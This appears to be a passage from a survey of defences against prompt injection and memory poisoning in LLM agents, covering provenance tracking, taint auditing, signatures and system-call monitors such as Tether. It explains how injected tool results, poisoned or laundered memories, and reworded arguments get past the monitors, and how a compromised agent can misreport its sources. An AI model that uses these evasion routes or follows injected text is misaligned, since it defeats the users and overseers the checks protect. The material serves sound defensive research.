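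The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the mix of scenarios. In 14 of them, the agent writes about the same topic as the source without using the source, and NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14. It raised only two false alarms on the other 186. Research agents constantly write about topics they have just read about, so false alarms could be much more common in practice.

The similarity thresholds raise another doubt. NeuroTaint normally reports a flow when the similarity of meaning reaches 0.60, but its threshold for "safe-control policies" is 0.95. If this means that the harmless scenarios had a stricter threshold, the test setup depended on the correct answers, and the 8% is too low.

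TaintBench also labels what each scenario was designed to produce, which may differ from what happened in the run. When Claude Opus 4.6 replaced GPT-4.1 mini as the agent, the share of flows NeuroTaint found fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. Cai and colleagues suggest that stronger models often stop an attack before it reaches a sink. In those runs there may have been no flow to find, but the benchmark still counts a miss.

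Auditing adds little overhead, averaging 0.25 seconds for each unit of execution and about 457 tokens for each question to the language model. An operator could also have a model review the results. When Claude Opus 4.6 judged which of the 203 flagged scenarios contained an unsafe action, it dismissed all 16 false alarms but also eight real flows. However, its prompt explained that artificial test markers stood for sensitive content, a hint that a reviewer of real runs wouldn't have.

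### Is the comparison with FIDES fair?

Cai and colleagues used FIDES as the baseline on TaintBench and reported that it missed 92 of the 200 flows and raised 106 false alarms. It therefore flagged 54% of the scenarios with a flow and 53% of those without one, which is close to chance.

FIDES was built to restrict what an agent can do during a run, and it blocks a call when it can't rule out untrusted influence. TaintBench instead tests whether the influence actually occurred. The baseline treats a path from a source to a sink as strong evidence that it did, so it raises many false alarms. These are some evidence of over-tainting, but FIDES reduces over-tainting by hiding untrusted text in variables. The baseline may not do this, since the paper's description of it mentions only labels and policies on tools.

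The misses are more surprising, because a system that labels the agent's whole context should flag any sink that follows an untrusted source in the same session, however subtle the influence. Yet the baseline missed 23 of the 40 cases of influence on a choice. On four of the 20 frameworks it raised no alarms at all, and these account for 40 of its 92 misses. This looks more like a problem with how the baseline was connected to those frameworks than a limit of labelling. The baseline also missed 25 of the 30 flows between sessions or agents. These misses point more to a limit of labelling, because labels carry over between sessions or agents only if the system stores them with the data.

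The gap nearly disappears on InjecAgent, a benchmark for recognising unsafe actions, where the baseline's F1 score was 99.3 out of 100 and NeuroTaint's was 99.4. Cai and colleagues describe FIDES as complementary to their system. A test of what FIDES is designed to do would count the harmful calls that ran and the tasks that agents completed. NeuroTaint couldn't compete on that test because it doesn't stop calls from running.

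### Agent-Sentry

A simpler approach is to ask the agent where its data came from. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) adds fields to each tool's definition in which the agent reports each argument's source and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. Agent-Sentry removes these fields before the tool runs.

Agent-Sentry first uses a classifier trained on earlier runs to estimate the probability that a call is malicious, mainly from the order of calls and the sources of the arguments. It allows the call if the probability is below 0.33 and blocks it at 0.66 or above. For probabilities in between, it checks an allowlist of recipients, account numbers and similar values from earlier legitimate runs. The call passes if the value is on the list and comes from a trusted source. If the call is still undecided, a language model compares it with the user's request and with short excerpts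 of the untrusted text.

In one case, a user asks an agent to delete a calendar event, and an injection tells it to email Lily. Lily's address is on the allowlist because other users have legitimately emailed her. But in this run the address came from an untrusted tool result, so being on the allowlist isn't enough to approve the call. The model judge finds that the user didn't ask to email anyone and blocks it. An allowlist alone would either let this attack through or block every user's emails to Lily.

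On the benchmark that Sequeira and Iqbal built, Agent-Sentry blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of harmless runs. The first two checks take less than 10 milliseconds per run. The judge takes 1.2 seconds per call, but only 3.1% of decisions went to it. When they trained the system on this benchmark and tested it on the original tasks of AgentDojo and AgentDyn, it blocked 90.9% of attacks but allowed only 64.4% of harmless runs. In the same test, a version with simple rules in place of the classifier blocked 95.0% of attacks and allowed 79.1% of harmless runs.

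The abstract reports higher figures for AgentDojo and AgentDyn, with 94.3% of attacks blocked and 95.1% of harmless runs allowed. Sequeira and Iqbal obtained these by building the rules and the allowlist from the same runs they tested on. They argue that this allows a fair comparison with competing systems whose policies cover the whole benchmark, but the results are weak evidence of how Agent-Sentry would handle new tasks. When tested on separate runs, the same version blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of harmless runs.

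### When the agent's report is wrong

An injection that controls the agent could also make it misreport its sources. For example, the agent might take an account number from an email and attribute it to the user. He et al. reject self-explanation because a compromised model can fabricate a justification for whatever it has done.

Agent-Sentry catches the simplest false reports about where a value came from. If the agent attributes an account number to the user's request, Agent-Sentry looks for the number there. It also searches the untrusted text for each value, and it treats a source that it can't identify as unknown. These checks work well for account numbers and addresses, which an agent has to reproduce exactly.

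These checks work less well when the agent says it derived or generated a value. A summary may draw on an email without sharing any sentence with it, and the agent's report on where arguments came from doesn't cover why it chose to act at all. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that their checks reduce the dependence on the agent's report but don't remove it. They tested three wordings of the injections and blocked 90.8% to 92.3% of attacks, but none of the wordings was designed to make the agent misreport its sources.

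An attack may succeed even when the agent correctly reports where its information came from. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and an attacker has planted a convincing fake invoice, the agent can truthfully report that the account number came from the invoice. The judge checks for text that seems out of place, such as a command in the middle of a description, and Sequeira and Iqbal say it won't reliably catch a fake that resembles a real invoice.

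*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, notes that NeuroTaint, Agent-Sentry and FIDES are all preprints that have not been peer reviewed. It advises readers to give conclusions in this area less weight than those about better-established kinds of tracing. This seems sensible, especially where a system's inventors also wrote the benchmark.

### AGATE

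AGATE (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) makes decisions without using a language model or relying on the agent's own claims. It records the text and file paths that the agent reads, storing the text as fingerprints of overlapping 12-character pieces. When a later call would send data across a protected boundary, AGATE compares the outgoing fields with those records.

Suppose an agent follows a maintenance guide and copies a "deployment check" value from a file into a public DNS record, and the value is really the server's password for an outside service. Neither reading the file nor updating the record looks harmful. If AGATE has recorded the file, it can detect the value in the DNS update and block the update, even though the value doesn't look like a credential. Zhang and colleagues use this example to explain the design. They ran the attack only without AGATE, so they didn't test whether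 AGATE would stop it.

AGATE separately checks who authorised the call. When a person approves a call, AGATE creates a grant for that exact tool and those exact arguments. By default, the grant lasts 30 minutes and covers three uses. If the agent changes the recipient or the amount, it needs a new approval. Text in a document can't create a grant, because AGATE accepts only approvals reported by the harness and permissions that the operator set in advance.

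Matching text can block legitimate calls when an agent's job is to reuse text. AGATE denied at least one call in six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Of the eight denials, five blocked legitimate reuse of content, two came from mistaken matches between file names, and one correctly applied the operator's rule. The agents did not necessarily fail those six tasks, since an agent can sometimes carry on after a denial, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how many tasks were completed.

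Matching also missed a harmful call. A user asked an agent to clean up a mailbox and to delete messages permanently only with standing permission. A planted memory file falsely stated that this permission had been given. AGATE denied one call because its content matched a recorded source, but the agent rewrote the arguments and its next call reached the simulated deletion tool. Zhang and colleagues say translation can also evade matching. The design includes a way to decode disguised text, but they didn't evaluate it.

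Rewriting can hide copied text from a matching rule, but it invalidates a grant that approves exact arguments. Operators lose this protection if they allow a tool in general, because the agent then needs no specific approval to use it. Requiring exact approvals keeps the protection but causes more interruptions.

### Rerunning the model without a source

Another approach is to run the model again with a source removed and see whether it still proposes the same call. CausalArmor, which Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, reconstructed for their tests, removes one source at a time. If $S(a \mid C)$ measures how strongly the model supports action $a$ in context $C$, the contribution of source $s$ is roughly

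$$\Delta_s = S(a \mid C) - S(a \mid C \setminus s)$$

CausalArmor compares how much the user's request and the untrusted text each contribute to a call. A call that depends mostly on the untrusted text looks more like an attack.

AttriGuard, by He and colleagues, keeps the external text but weakens any instructions in it. Before each tool call runs, AttriGuard has the agent choose its next action again, using versions of the tool results meant to keep useful facts, such as prices and names, while removing commands. If the agent proposes much the same call, AttriGuard treats the original call as supported by the user's request. If the call disappears or changes substantially, it treats the original call as the likely result of an injection.

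Starting the rerun from the steps the agent actually took makes this comparison more reliable, because a harmless early difference can't grow into a completely different plan. Comparing what the calls would do also helps, because it prevents small changes in wording from triggering a block.

AttriGuard uses about twice as many tokens as an unprotected agent. In He and colleagues' tests, fixed injections never succeeded against it, and agents completed only about 3% fewer tasks. Attackers who knew the defence and could adapt to its responses succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini 2.5 as the agent. Other defences that had done well against fixed injections let through 29.5% to 82.0% of these adaptive attacks. He and colleagues say that AttriGuard is not provably robust, and they exclude tasks where the user hands a decision entirely to untrusted text, such as "complete the to-do list in this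 file".

### What a rerun can prove

A language model may propose a different call in the rerun purely by chance. Repeating the rerun helps, but slowly. If the call reappears in all of 20 independent reruns, we can be 95% confident only that the true chance of it disappearing is below about 14%:

$$1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

Removing sources one at a time can also miss a real influence. Suppose two emails contain the same injected instruction. Removing either one leaves the other, so the agent still makes the harmful call and neither email appears necessary. NeuroTaint also tests sources one by one, so it could make the same mistake. Removing all the untrusted text together avoids this, but the test can't show which email caused the call.

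Influence also doesn't show whether a call was authorised, which is the more basic problem. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Alice, and the agent looks up her account number with a banking tool. The tool's result has to influence the payment, because the agent needs the number to pay her. If the agent pays Mallory instead, the tool's result may have influenced that payment too.

Ahad and colleagues constructed 24 cases like this, each with an authorised call and a version the user hadn't authorised. In every case, moving a required value, such as the account number, from the user's request to a tool result made the authorised call look more like an attack. On average, this harmless move changed the kind of score CausalArmor uses more than switching to the unauthorised call did. In ordinary benchmark tasks, the user's request had the greater influence in 75.0% of decisions when it supplied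 the needed value, but in only 16.7% when the agent had to look it up.

The researchers also tested AttriGuard, which blocked 47.1% of the authorised calls and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones. AttriGuard allows a call automatically if it survives the rerun and reviews the rest. The review was stricter with unauthorised calls, but AttriGuard allowed 57.5% of them without review, compared with 29.2% of authorised calls. These rates don't predict how AttriGuard would do against real attacks, because the researchers supplied the unauthorised calls. In a test of live agents on 14 tasks containing text that conflicted with the user's request, AttriGuard cut the rate of unauthorised outcomes from 24.3% to 2.9%.

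Agent-Sentry's drop to 64.4% on the original benchmark tasks has a similar cause. Users in those tasks often leave the agent to find the account number or recipient, so the details of both a harmless payment and an injected one can come from untrusted text. Better tracing would not remove this overlap, and only the user's request or an explicit approval can establish which payment was authorised.

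### Guarantees and estimates

Most of these methods can stop a call before it runs, but few can guarantee anything about what influenced it:

| Method | When it acts | What its verdict rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Mark every output (FIDES) | Before the call | A guarantee, if the labels and policies are right |
| Rewrite the response from fewer messages | Before the call | A guarantee about the removed text, apart from the choice of what to remove |
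| Exact approvals (AGATE) | Before the call | A guarantee that someone approved this call, whatever influenced it |
| Text matching (AGATE) | Before the call | A fixed rule that reworded text can evade |
| Reported sources (Agent-Sentry) | Before the call | An estimate that depends partly on the agent's honesty |
| Rerun with weakened text (AttriGuard) | Before the call | An estimate from a small number of reruns |
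| Audit of a finished run (NeuroTaint) | Afterwards | An estimate for each source and sink |

AGATE can block calls only where the harness allows it. Zhang and colleagues connected it to three harnesses, and in one of them, OpenCode, their adapter could only record what it found. They didn't measure how much delay AGATE adds to a running agent.

NeuroTaint's low overhead suggests that it could run before each sensitive call instead of afterwards. But a false alarm would then stop the agent's work, rather than just taking some of a reviewer's time as it does in an audit. NeuroTaint tends to flag any text that shares a topic with a source, so as a checkpoint it would often interrupt a research agent needlessly.

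Operators can also combine estimates with labels. If an estimate can only add blocks to those the labels already require, its mistakes make the agent somewhat less useful but leave the guarantee intact. Letting an estimate remove labels from text that seems to have had no influence is riskier, because a single missed influence may let an attacker's instruction pass every later check. The method of Siddiqui et al. largely avoids this danger because it discards the original response and has the model write a new one without that text.

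## Provenance in memory that outlives a session

Many agents keep notes between sessions so users don't have to repeat their preferences, contacts or plans. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets false or malicious text into these notes, and the agent acts on it in a later session. The attacker needs access only once, for example through a web page the agent reads.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe how most memory systems work. Before session $t$, the system searches the stored memory $M_{t-1}$ for entries that fit the user's request $x_t$ and adds the results $c_t$ to the model's context. After the session, it updates the memory from the session's record $\tau_t$:

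$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

The search $\rho$ often ranks entries by similarity of meaning, and the update $U$ often has a language model condense the session into a few notes. The model carries no other context from one session to the next, so a label on untrusted data reaches the next session only if $U$ stores it and $\rho$ returns it.

### From Monday's web page to Friday's payment

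Suppose a user asks an agent on Monday to research a supplier, Acme, and on Friday to pay Acme's bill. A page the agent reads on Monday falsely gives account C as Acme's new bank account.

| Stage | What the system has | What it can tell about the origin |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, reading | The web page, as a tool result | The harness knows that the text came from the web |
| Monday, writing | The agent's note, "Acme's account is C" | Nothing, unless the memory system stores the page's label with the note |
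| Friday, retrieval | The note, next to the user's request | The note looks like something the agent already knew |
| Friday, use | A payment to account C | The account number came from the agent's own memory |

The information's origin is lost when the agent writes the note. A monitor that sees only Friday's session can't recover it, even with a perfect record, because the agent read the web page on Monday. A monitor on Monday would have seen the page but no payment to block.

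Treating all memory as untrusted would stop the payment, but it would also stop payments to accounts the user had dictated. NeuroTaint can follow text through stored memory, but only in an audit after the payment has gone through.

### Laundering

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls this loss provenance laundering. A summary keeps an outside instruction but drops the sign that it came from an untrusted source, so the instruction looks like the user's own history or an earlier confirmation. In the paper's example, a web page tells the agent to resume a workflow called PM-A011 when it sets up monitoring, and the agent's memory then lists PM-A011 as one of the user's workflows. The instruction now has authority that the web page never had, and a filter that looks for suspicious wording will find none.

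In one experiment, six small open-weight models wrote memories from a prompt that asked for helpful notes and didn't mention how far to trust each source. With Qwen2.5-3B on attacks adapted from AgentDojo, 99.0% of the resulting memories presented outside content as user history or something similar, but only 8.3% of the attacks led to the harmful action. A low attack success rate can therefore hide a memory full of entries that misstate their source, which another task or a more compliant model might act on. These models are old, and newer ones may be better at keeping track of sources.

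*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes two other ways to launder a claim. A trusted tool may return text the attacker wrote, such as a company directory that displays whatever each supplier enters. An attacker can also plant the same claim in several places, so it seems to have independent support.

### Five memory systems under attack

Yang and colleagues tested how far a single poisoned observation gets in five existing memory systems. They chained AgentDojo tasks into sequences of 3 to 35 sessions and added a malicious instruction to one tool result in the first session. The attacker did nothing after that, so any effect on later sessions had to pass through memory. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. In each cell, the first figure is for a plain instruction, and the second is for one that another model refined by trial and error against that memory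 system.

| Memory system | What it stores | Runs that stored the poison | Later sessions that retrieved it | Later tasks where the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 99% → 98% | 90% → 93% | 21% → 44% |
| Memora | Facts linked to full episodes | 98% → 99% | 86% → 93% | 20% → 30% |
| Letta | Layers of memory, with a core that stays in context | 99% → 96% | 65% → 72% | 15% → 46% |
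| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 61% → 77% | 57% → 72% | 8% → 21% |
| Graphiti | A graph of entities and relations | 98% → 100% | 33% → 31% | 8% → 9% |

Four of the five systems stored the poison almost every time, and they differed mainly in how often they retrieved it. Graphiti stores the full text of a session but returns short facts about how things are related. In a run that Yang and colleagues inspected, those facts left out the malicious instruction. Graphiti's low attack success rate therefore seems to be a side effect of how it searches, since it doesn't check where an entry came from. The systems also return different amounts of text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the storage format.

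The poison also spread into new entries. An agent that follows a poisoned memory may record what it did, and the new record can contain the instruction too, so deleting the original entry would leave the copies in place. Depending on the system, 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved poisoned entries retrieved at least one of these copies with the plain instruction, and 37% to 63% did with the refined instruction.

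In longer sequences of up to 60 sessions, the attack faded in four of the systems. In Letta it still succeeded in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later, probably because part of Letta's memory stays in every context. But when Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, Letta became the most resistant system, with no successful attacks in later sessions. The order in the table is therefore a poor guide to which system is safest in practice.

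Memora did worst with a full memory. The attack succeeded in only 5.3% of its later tasks, but 45% of the runs had at least one success. The 45% figure matters more if the attacker wants a single large payment.

### What checks at writing time miss

One defence is to inspect each entry before storing it. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,227 cases, ten models and three simple memory designs, which store whole passages, separate facts or summarised notes. The design that stores whole passages was the most vulnerable because it keeps the attacker's text intact, and the one that stores separate facts was the least vulnerable.

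The cases cover three forms of poison. A single record might falsely state that a company's software interface has moved to the attacker's address. A split attack spreads such a claim over several records: there are two deployment environments, the new one is faster, and the new one has this address. A dormant record has no effect until a particular task comes up, such as an instruction to copy the month-end financial report to an outside address. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent did what the attacker wanted:

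| Defence | Single record | Split over records | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check at writing time | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language model as judge at writing time | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Rank memories by reliability of source | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Several defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The consistency check stopped most of the attacks that used a single record, but it missed many more of those that used several. Gao and colleagues argue that checking a record when it is written is too early, because the record may become harmful only in combination with others or in a later task. This is convincing for attacks split across records, since a note that there are two deployment environments, for example, looks harmless on its own.

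It is less convincing for dormant attacks. The instruction to copy the report to an outside address is fully visible when the agent stores it, but the check can't determine whether it is legitimate, because the same sentence is a reasonable request if it comes from the user and an attack if it comes from a web page. Knowing the source would help, but not always, because some of the attacks in *MemPoison* arrive as user input.

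A memory's source also has to affect what the agent may do. Ranking memories by the reliability of their source hardly reduced the single-record and dormant attacks, perhaps because a low-ranked record still reaches the model when few other records fit the question.

### What a signature proves

MemLineage (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) records the source of each memory entry with a digital signature. The user, the agent and each approved tool have their own private keys and sign the entries they write. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the key's holder signed an entry and that its text has not changed since. MemLineage also keeps an append-only log of entries, so a deletion leaves a visible record.

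A signature does not show that an entry is true or harmless, or that its writer relied on good sources. Monday's note about account C would have a valid signature, because the agent wrote it.

In a test with three attacks, signatures alone stopped only the one whose entries came from an unregistered key. They didn't stop poisoned content that the agent had saved under its own key, or poisoned content that it had first paraphrased.

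MemLineage therefore also keeps a graph of derivations. When the agent writes an entry $c$, MemLineage links it to each recorded item $p$ that was in the model's context. Each link has a weight $w(p,c)$ between 0 and 1, which estimates how much $p$ influenced $c$. Trust labels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, and a new entry gets the worst label among the items whose weight exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

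$$\text{trust}(c) = \max_{p \in P_c} \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \tau] \cdot \text{trust}(p)$$

Here $P_c$ is the set of linked items, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the weight exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose Monday's note drew on the web page (label 3, weight 0.8) and the user's contact list (label 0, weight 0.4). With a threshold of 0.3, the note gets label 3. When the agent proposes Friday's payment, MemLineage finds account C in an entry with that label. Depending on the operator's settings, it can refuse the payment, ask the user, or substitute an account number from a trusted source.

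Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label survives any number of summaries as long as every link on the way exceeds the threshold. The proof doesn't show that the weights are right. The simplest method gives every item in the context a weight of 1, which keeps the label but causes over-tainting. Having a language model estimate the weights is more selective, but the label can fade as the agent summarises its own summaries. If the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later one has 70% of the weight before it, the fifth has

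$$0.9 \times 0.7^4 \approx 0.22$$

This is below the threshold of 0.3, so the fifth summary loses the label. MemLineage treats an entry with no strong links as trusted, so an attacker who gets the judging model to assign low weights can make an untrusted entry pass as trusted. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge this and note that operators can make "untrusted" the default, though this causes more false alarms.

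The complete system stopped all three attacks, but the attacks were scripted, every link had a weight of 1, and no live language model was involved. The test shows that the mechanism works as designed, but it doesn't measure how often real agents would be fooled. In a small live test, GPT-5.3-Codex summarised an outside document in one session and worked from the summary in the next. It sent the attacker's email in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage.

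In the threat model, the attacker may know the whole design and control web pages, documents and tool outputs, but can't steal signing keys or tamper with the harness or the model.

### Tying stored origin to a tool call

Xu and colleagues' Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall looks for the particular memory that supports a tool call's arguments. The harness stores the source of each memory as separate data that the model writing the summary can't change. From least to most trusted, the ranks are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. Each claim $q$ in a memory gets at most the rank of its least trusted source:

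$$\text{auth}(q) \preceq \min_{o \,\in\, \text{supp}(q)} \text{auth}(o)$$

where $\text{supp}(q)$ is the set of observations that support the claim. Before a tool call runs, the firewall looks for memories that the call refers to directly. If there are none, it compares arguments such as account numbers, addresses and file names with the stored data. If several memories match equally well, it uses the lowest rank among them.

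The rank a call needs depends on its risk. Reading requires only external support, but payments, messages and password changes require a memory that the user has confirmed. On Friday, account C would match Monday's note, which is ranked "external", so the payment couldn't run until the user confirmed it. A confirmed memory of Acme's postal address wouldn't help, because it doesn't support the account number. The confirmation is a form of endorsement, limited to one target.

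When Qwen2.5-14B wrote the memories, 28 of 30 synthetic attacks succeeded without a defence. None succeeded with the firewall, which also allowed all 12 legitimate actions. This result almost follows from the test's design, because the firewall checks for a recorded confirmation, which every legitimate action had and no attack did.

In tests of the separate parts, 96.7% of synthetic attacks succeeded with Qwen2.5-3B when the summaries mentioned the source in words but no gate checked the tool calls, compared with 86.7% for ordinary summaries. Reminding the agent where a memory came from therefore didn't make the attacks less successful. A gate without stored provenance stopped the attacks, but it also blocked every legitimate action in the synthetic tests.

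The firewall depends on correct data from the harness. When Xu and colleagues forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, and when they labelled 10% of risky actions as less risky, 11.2% did. Missing data is safer than incorrect data because the firewall treats it as the worst case. When 20% of entries lacked provenance, no attack succeeded, but the share of legitimate actions that ran fell to 81.4%. The threat model excludes attackers who trick the user into giving a real confirmation.

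A legitimate action can also fail because the search doesn't return the memory that contains the confirmation. With 20 irrelevant memories added, 79.4% of legitimate actions succeeded when each search returned 10 memories, and 99.0% succeeded when it returned 20.

### Fixing an entry's authority when it is written

When the agent stores an entry in memory, Louck's design sets what that entry may later be used for. Entries from the user or a trusted tool may support consequential actions. The agent's own notes may inform its work, but untrusted entries may not support consequential actions. The same limit applies to any note derived from untrusted text, however the agent words it, and to a trusted tool's output if any of the tool's inputs were untrusted.

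The limit can be lifted only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the value, or if the user approves the exact action with a single-use authorisation that specifies the tool, the value and the amount. On Friday, the agent could pay account C if both the company's supplier register and the bank confirmed the account number, but ten web pages with the same number would not be enough.

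Louck reproduced four published memory attacks and ran them on eight models. The attacks succeeded 38.2% of the time without a defence and in 0 of 1,152 attempts with it. The agents completed 264 of 384 ordinary tasks both with and without the defence. The confirmation rule seems to preserve the agent's usefulness. In a related test without the rule, there were still no successful attacks, but task completion fell from 96% to 77%.

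These results assume that the monitor labels every source correctly, that the attacker can't forge a label, and that the user's approvals are genuine. Louck also tested attacks that take over trusted sources. Compromising one source wasn't enough for an attack to succeed, but with two independent sources compromised, 67% of attacks succeeded. Requiring three confirmations stopped those attacks too. Louck's design counts two sources that share an upstream provider as one, which matters because a single break-in could corrupt both.

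Louck's comparison of the design with other defences is less convincing. Laundering attacks succeeded 47% of the time against a defence modelled on MemLineage and 68% of the time against one modelled on CaMeL and FIDES, but Louck wrote both versions. The CaMeL and FIDES version treats stored memory as clean, so it could hardly have resisted memory poisoning. The MemLineage version treats a note as trusted once summarising has broken its link to the web page. MemLineage's simplest setting would keep that link, because it connects a note to everything in the context.

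Louck's own monitor also needs a record that the note came from the page, which the main benchmark provides from the start. With a closed agent, the monitor must also identify which stored value the agent used. Some of the tests do this by text matching, which Louck acknowledges can miss disguised values. Fixing authority when a value is written is a sensible rule, but it relies on a correct label from another source.

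The design also does not restrict the agent's answers. If the user asks for Acme's account number and pays by hand, the agent may still give account C, although it should show where the number came from.

### What the defences cost

Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured what memory defences cost when nobody is attacking. The agent read five long conversations and answered 255 questions about them from memory, and Bhowmik repeated each condition three times. The study therefore measures correct answers and tokens, not completed agent tasks. The defences are simplified versions of published ideas:

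| Defence | Change in correct answers (percentage points) | Extra tokens | Harmless content withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for known injection phrases | +0.7 | 0% | None |
| Provenance check | +0.8 | 0% | None |
| Model checks each turn before storage | +4.7 | 1.5% | 0.4% of turns |
| Model checks each retrieved memory | +0.6 | 3.0% | 2.2% of memories |
| All four | +4.7 | 4.5% | 0.4% of turns, 1.3% of memories |

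None of the defences caused a detectable loss of accuracy, though the study could easily have missed a loss of one or two points. Bhowmik doesn't count the gains of 4.7 points as a benefit, because blocking even one turn changes what the memory system stores afterwards. An earlier version of the study reported a loss of 4.4 points from checking retrieved memories, but 2.9 of those points came from answering the questions with a different model from the one used in the baseline.

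Some mistakes also don't show up in accuracy. The check on retrieved memories withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions, and an audit found no good reason for 48 of 50 sampled removals. Most of these removals didn't change the answer, but an agent with a long task might need the missing fact later.

The provenance check had no measured downside, but this means very little because the conversations don't record where each turn came from. The check treated every turn as the user's words, so it could never block anything.

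The larger drawback of provenance defences is probably that they interrupt the user. Louck's rules and those of Xu and colleagues both require an agent to get further confirmation before paying a new supplier whose account number it found on the web. The tests supplied these confirmations in advance, so they don't show how often an ordinary user would have to give one.

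## Where the monitor sits and what it can observe

Rules, labels and provenance records work only on actions that reach the monitor. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, describe the principle of complete mediation, which says that a system must check every access to every object. In their basic example, hardware checks every reference a program makes to memory, and the program has no other way to reach memory. An LLM agent usually has several ways to reach a file or a server, and Toyoda and colleagues found that a control can check only the actions that cross the point where it sits.

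Complete mediation also requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder advise caution about reusing the result of an earlier check. For example, if a harness stores the user's approval of `python build_report.py`, reusing that approval becomes risky once someone edits the script.

### One command, three records

Most monitors sit in one of three places. A gateway is a separate program on the network between the harness and its tool servers. A hook, such as the Claude Code script that blocks `rm -rf`, runs inside the harness before each tool call. An operating-system monitor records system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system to open files, start processes or send data.

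Suppose a user asks a coding agent to update the weekly sales report. The agent runs `python build_report.py`, and the script reads `sales.csv` and writes `report.txt`.

| Position | What the monitor records | What the record lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The text of the command if the call passes through the gateway, otherwise nothing | The files the script reads and writes |
| Hook in the harness | The tool's name, the command and the session | The files the script reads and writes |
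| Operating system | A Python process that opens the script and `sales.csv` and writes `report.txt` | The user's request and the tool call behind the process |

If an attacker edits the script so that it also uploads `sales.csv` to an outside server, the hook's record stays the same, but the operating system's record now includes a connection to that server. The hook could read the script before allowing the command, but predicting everything a program will do from its text is hard. Some harnesses also let a hook record actions without blocking them, as AGATE's adapter for OpenCode showed.

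The operating system's record is more complete but contains little information about why the agent acted. Writing `report.txt` produces the same system calls whether the request came from the user or from instructions injected in an email. According to Toyoda and colleagues, monitoring at this level also picks up processes unrelated to the agent.

*AgentSight* (2025) tries to let an operator compare what the model wrote with what its processes did. It uses eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the operating system's kernel, to read the agent's system calls and its encrypted network traffic, including the model's messages. However, the model's stated reason for an action may not be the real one.

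### Holding effects back

An operating-system monitor can't observe a command's effects until the command runs, and by then it may have done damage. *Tether*, from researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two universities, solves this by running each shell command in a temporary sandbox. The command can read the real files, but Tether stores any changes in a separate layer. If the policy allows everything the command did, Tether copies the changes to the real file system. Otherwise it discards them.

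A local proxy holds each outgoing network request, checks it against the policy in light of what the command has done so far, and then forwards or drops it. Tether can discard file changes at the end of the command, but it can't recall a request it has forwarded, even if the command later tries to change a protected file.

Tether also pauses any background process that outlives the main command, and can then end it or let it continue. Its tracing stops when the main command exits, so it can't track what a process does if allowed to continue.

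### From system calls to provenance

A complex command can make thousands of system calls, which would be hard to write rules about. Tether translates them into 11 abstract actions, such as reading, copying and uploading.

To do this, it keeps a set of source files for each process. When a process reads a file, Tether adds the file to the set, and it passes the set on to any process that receives the first one's output. When a process writes to a file, Tether chooses the abstract action by counting the sources:

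- With no source files, it records a plain write.
- With one, it records a copy from that file.
- With several, it records a combination of all of them.

If the process prints to the terminal, Tether records that the agent has read every source file, because the output enters the model's context. If the process sends data to a server, Tether records an upload of every source file.

In the sales example, the Python process reads both the script and `sales.csv` before it writes `report.txt`, so Tether would treat the report as a combination of the two. It would do so even if the script wrote only the word "done", because system calls don't show how a program uses the data it reads. This causes some over-tainting, but a script can't remove the link by encrypting, compressing or rewording the data, as it could if the monitor relied on matching text.

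### One rule for any number of copies

Tether's policy works on a security state with three parts:

$$S = \langle T, P, \sigma \rangle$$

Here $T$ is the label of the agent's context, $P$ is the agent's privilege level (ordinary or administrator), and $\sigma$ gives the label of each file and server. In the tested policy, each label combines a confidentiality level (Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret) with an integrity level (Trusted or Untrusted).

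Every allowed action updates the state. With $\oplus$ for Denning's join, and leaving out a detail about folders, the main updates are:

| Action | Update |
|---|---|
| The agent reads file $r$ | $T \leftarrow T \oplus \sigma(r)$ |
| A command copies file $s$ to file $d$ | $\sigma(d) \leftarrow \sigma(s)$ |
| The agent writes to file $d$ from its context | $\sigma(d) \leftarrow \sigma(d) \oplus T$ |

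Copying a sensitive file doesn't change $T$, because the model hasn't read the file. This serves the same purpose as the variables in FIDES.

*Tether* illustrates the policy with an agent that may upload status reports to GitHub but must not upload the company's server inventory:

| Command | Label of the report afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Upload `report.txt` | Public | Allowed |
| Copy the inventory over `report.txt` | Sensitive | Allowed |
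| Upload `report.txt` | Sensitive | Blocked |

The two uploads are the same command, but the report's label changed between them. If the agent first copies the inventory to a temporary file and from there to the report, each copy passes the label on, and the rule still blocks the upload.

Rules over a log of events can struggle with this. In *Tether*'s comparison, Dogwood, a temporal policy language from Amazon, needs a separate pattern for each chain of copies. If there are $m$ ways to copy a file, covering every chain of up to $k$ copies takes

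$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} m^j$$

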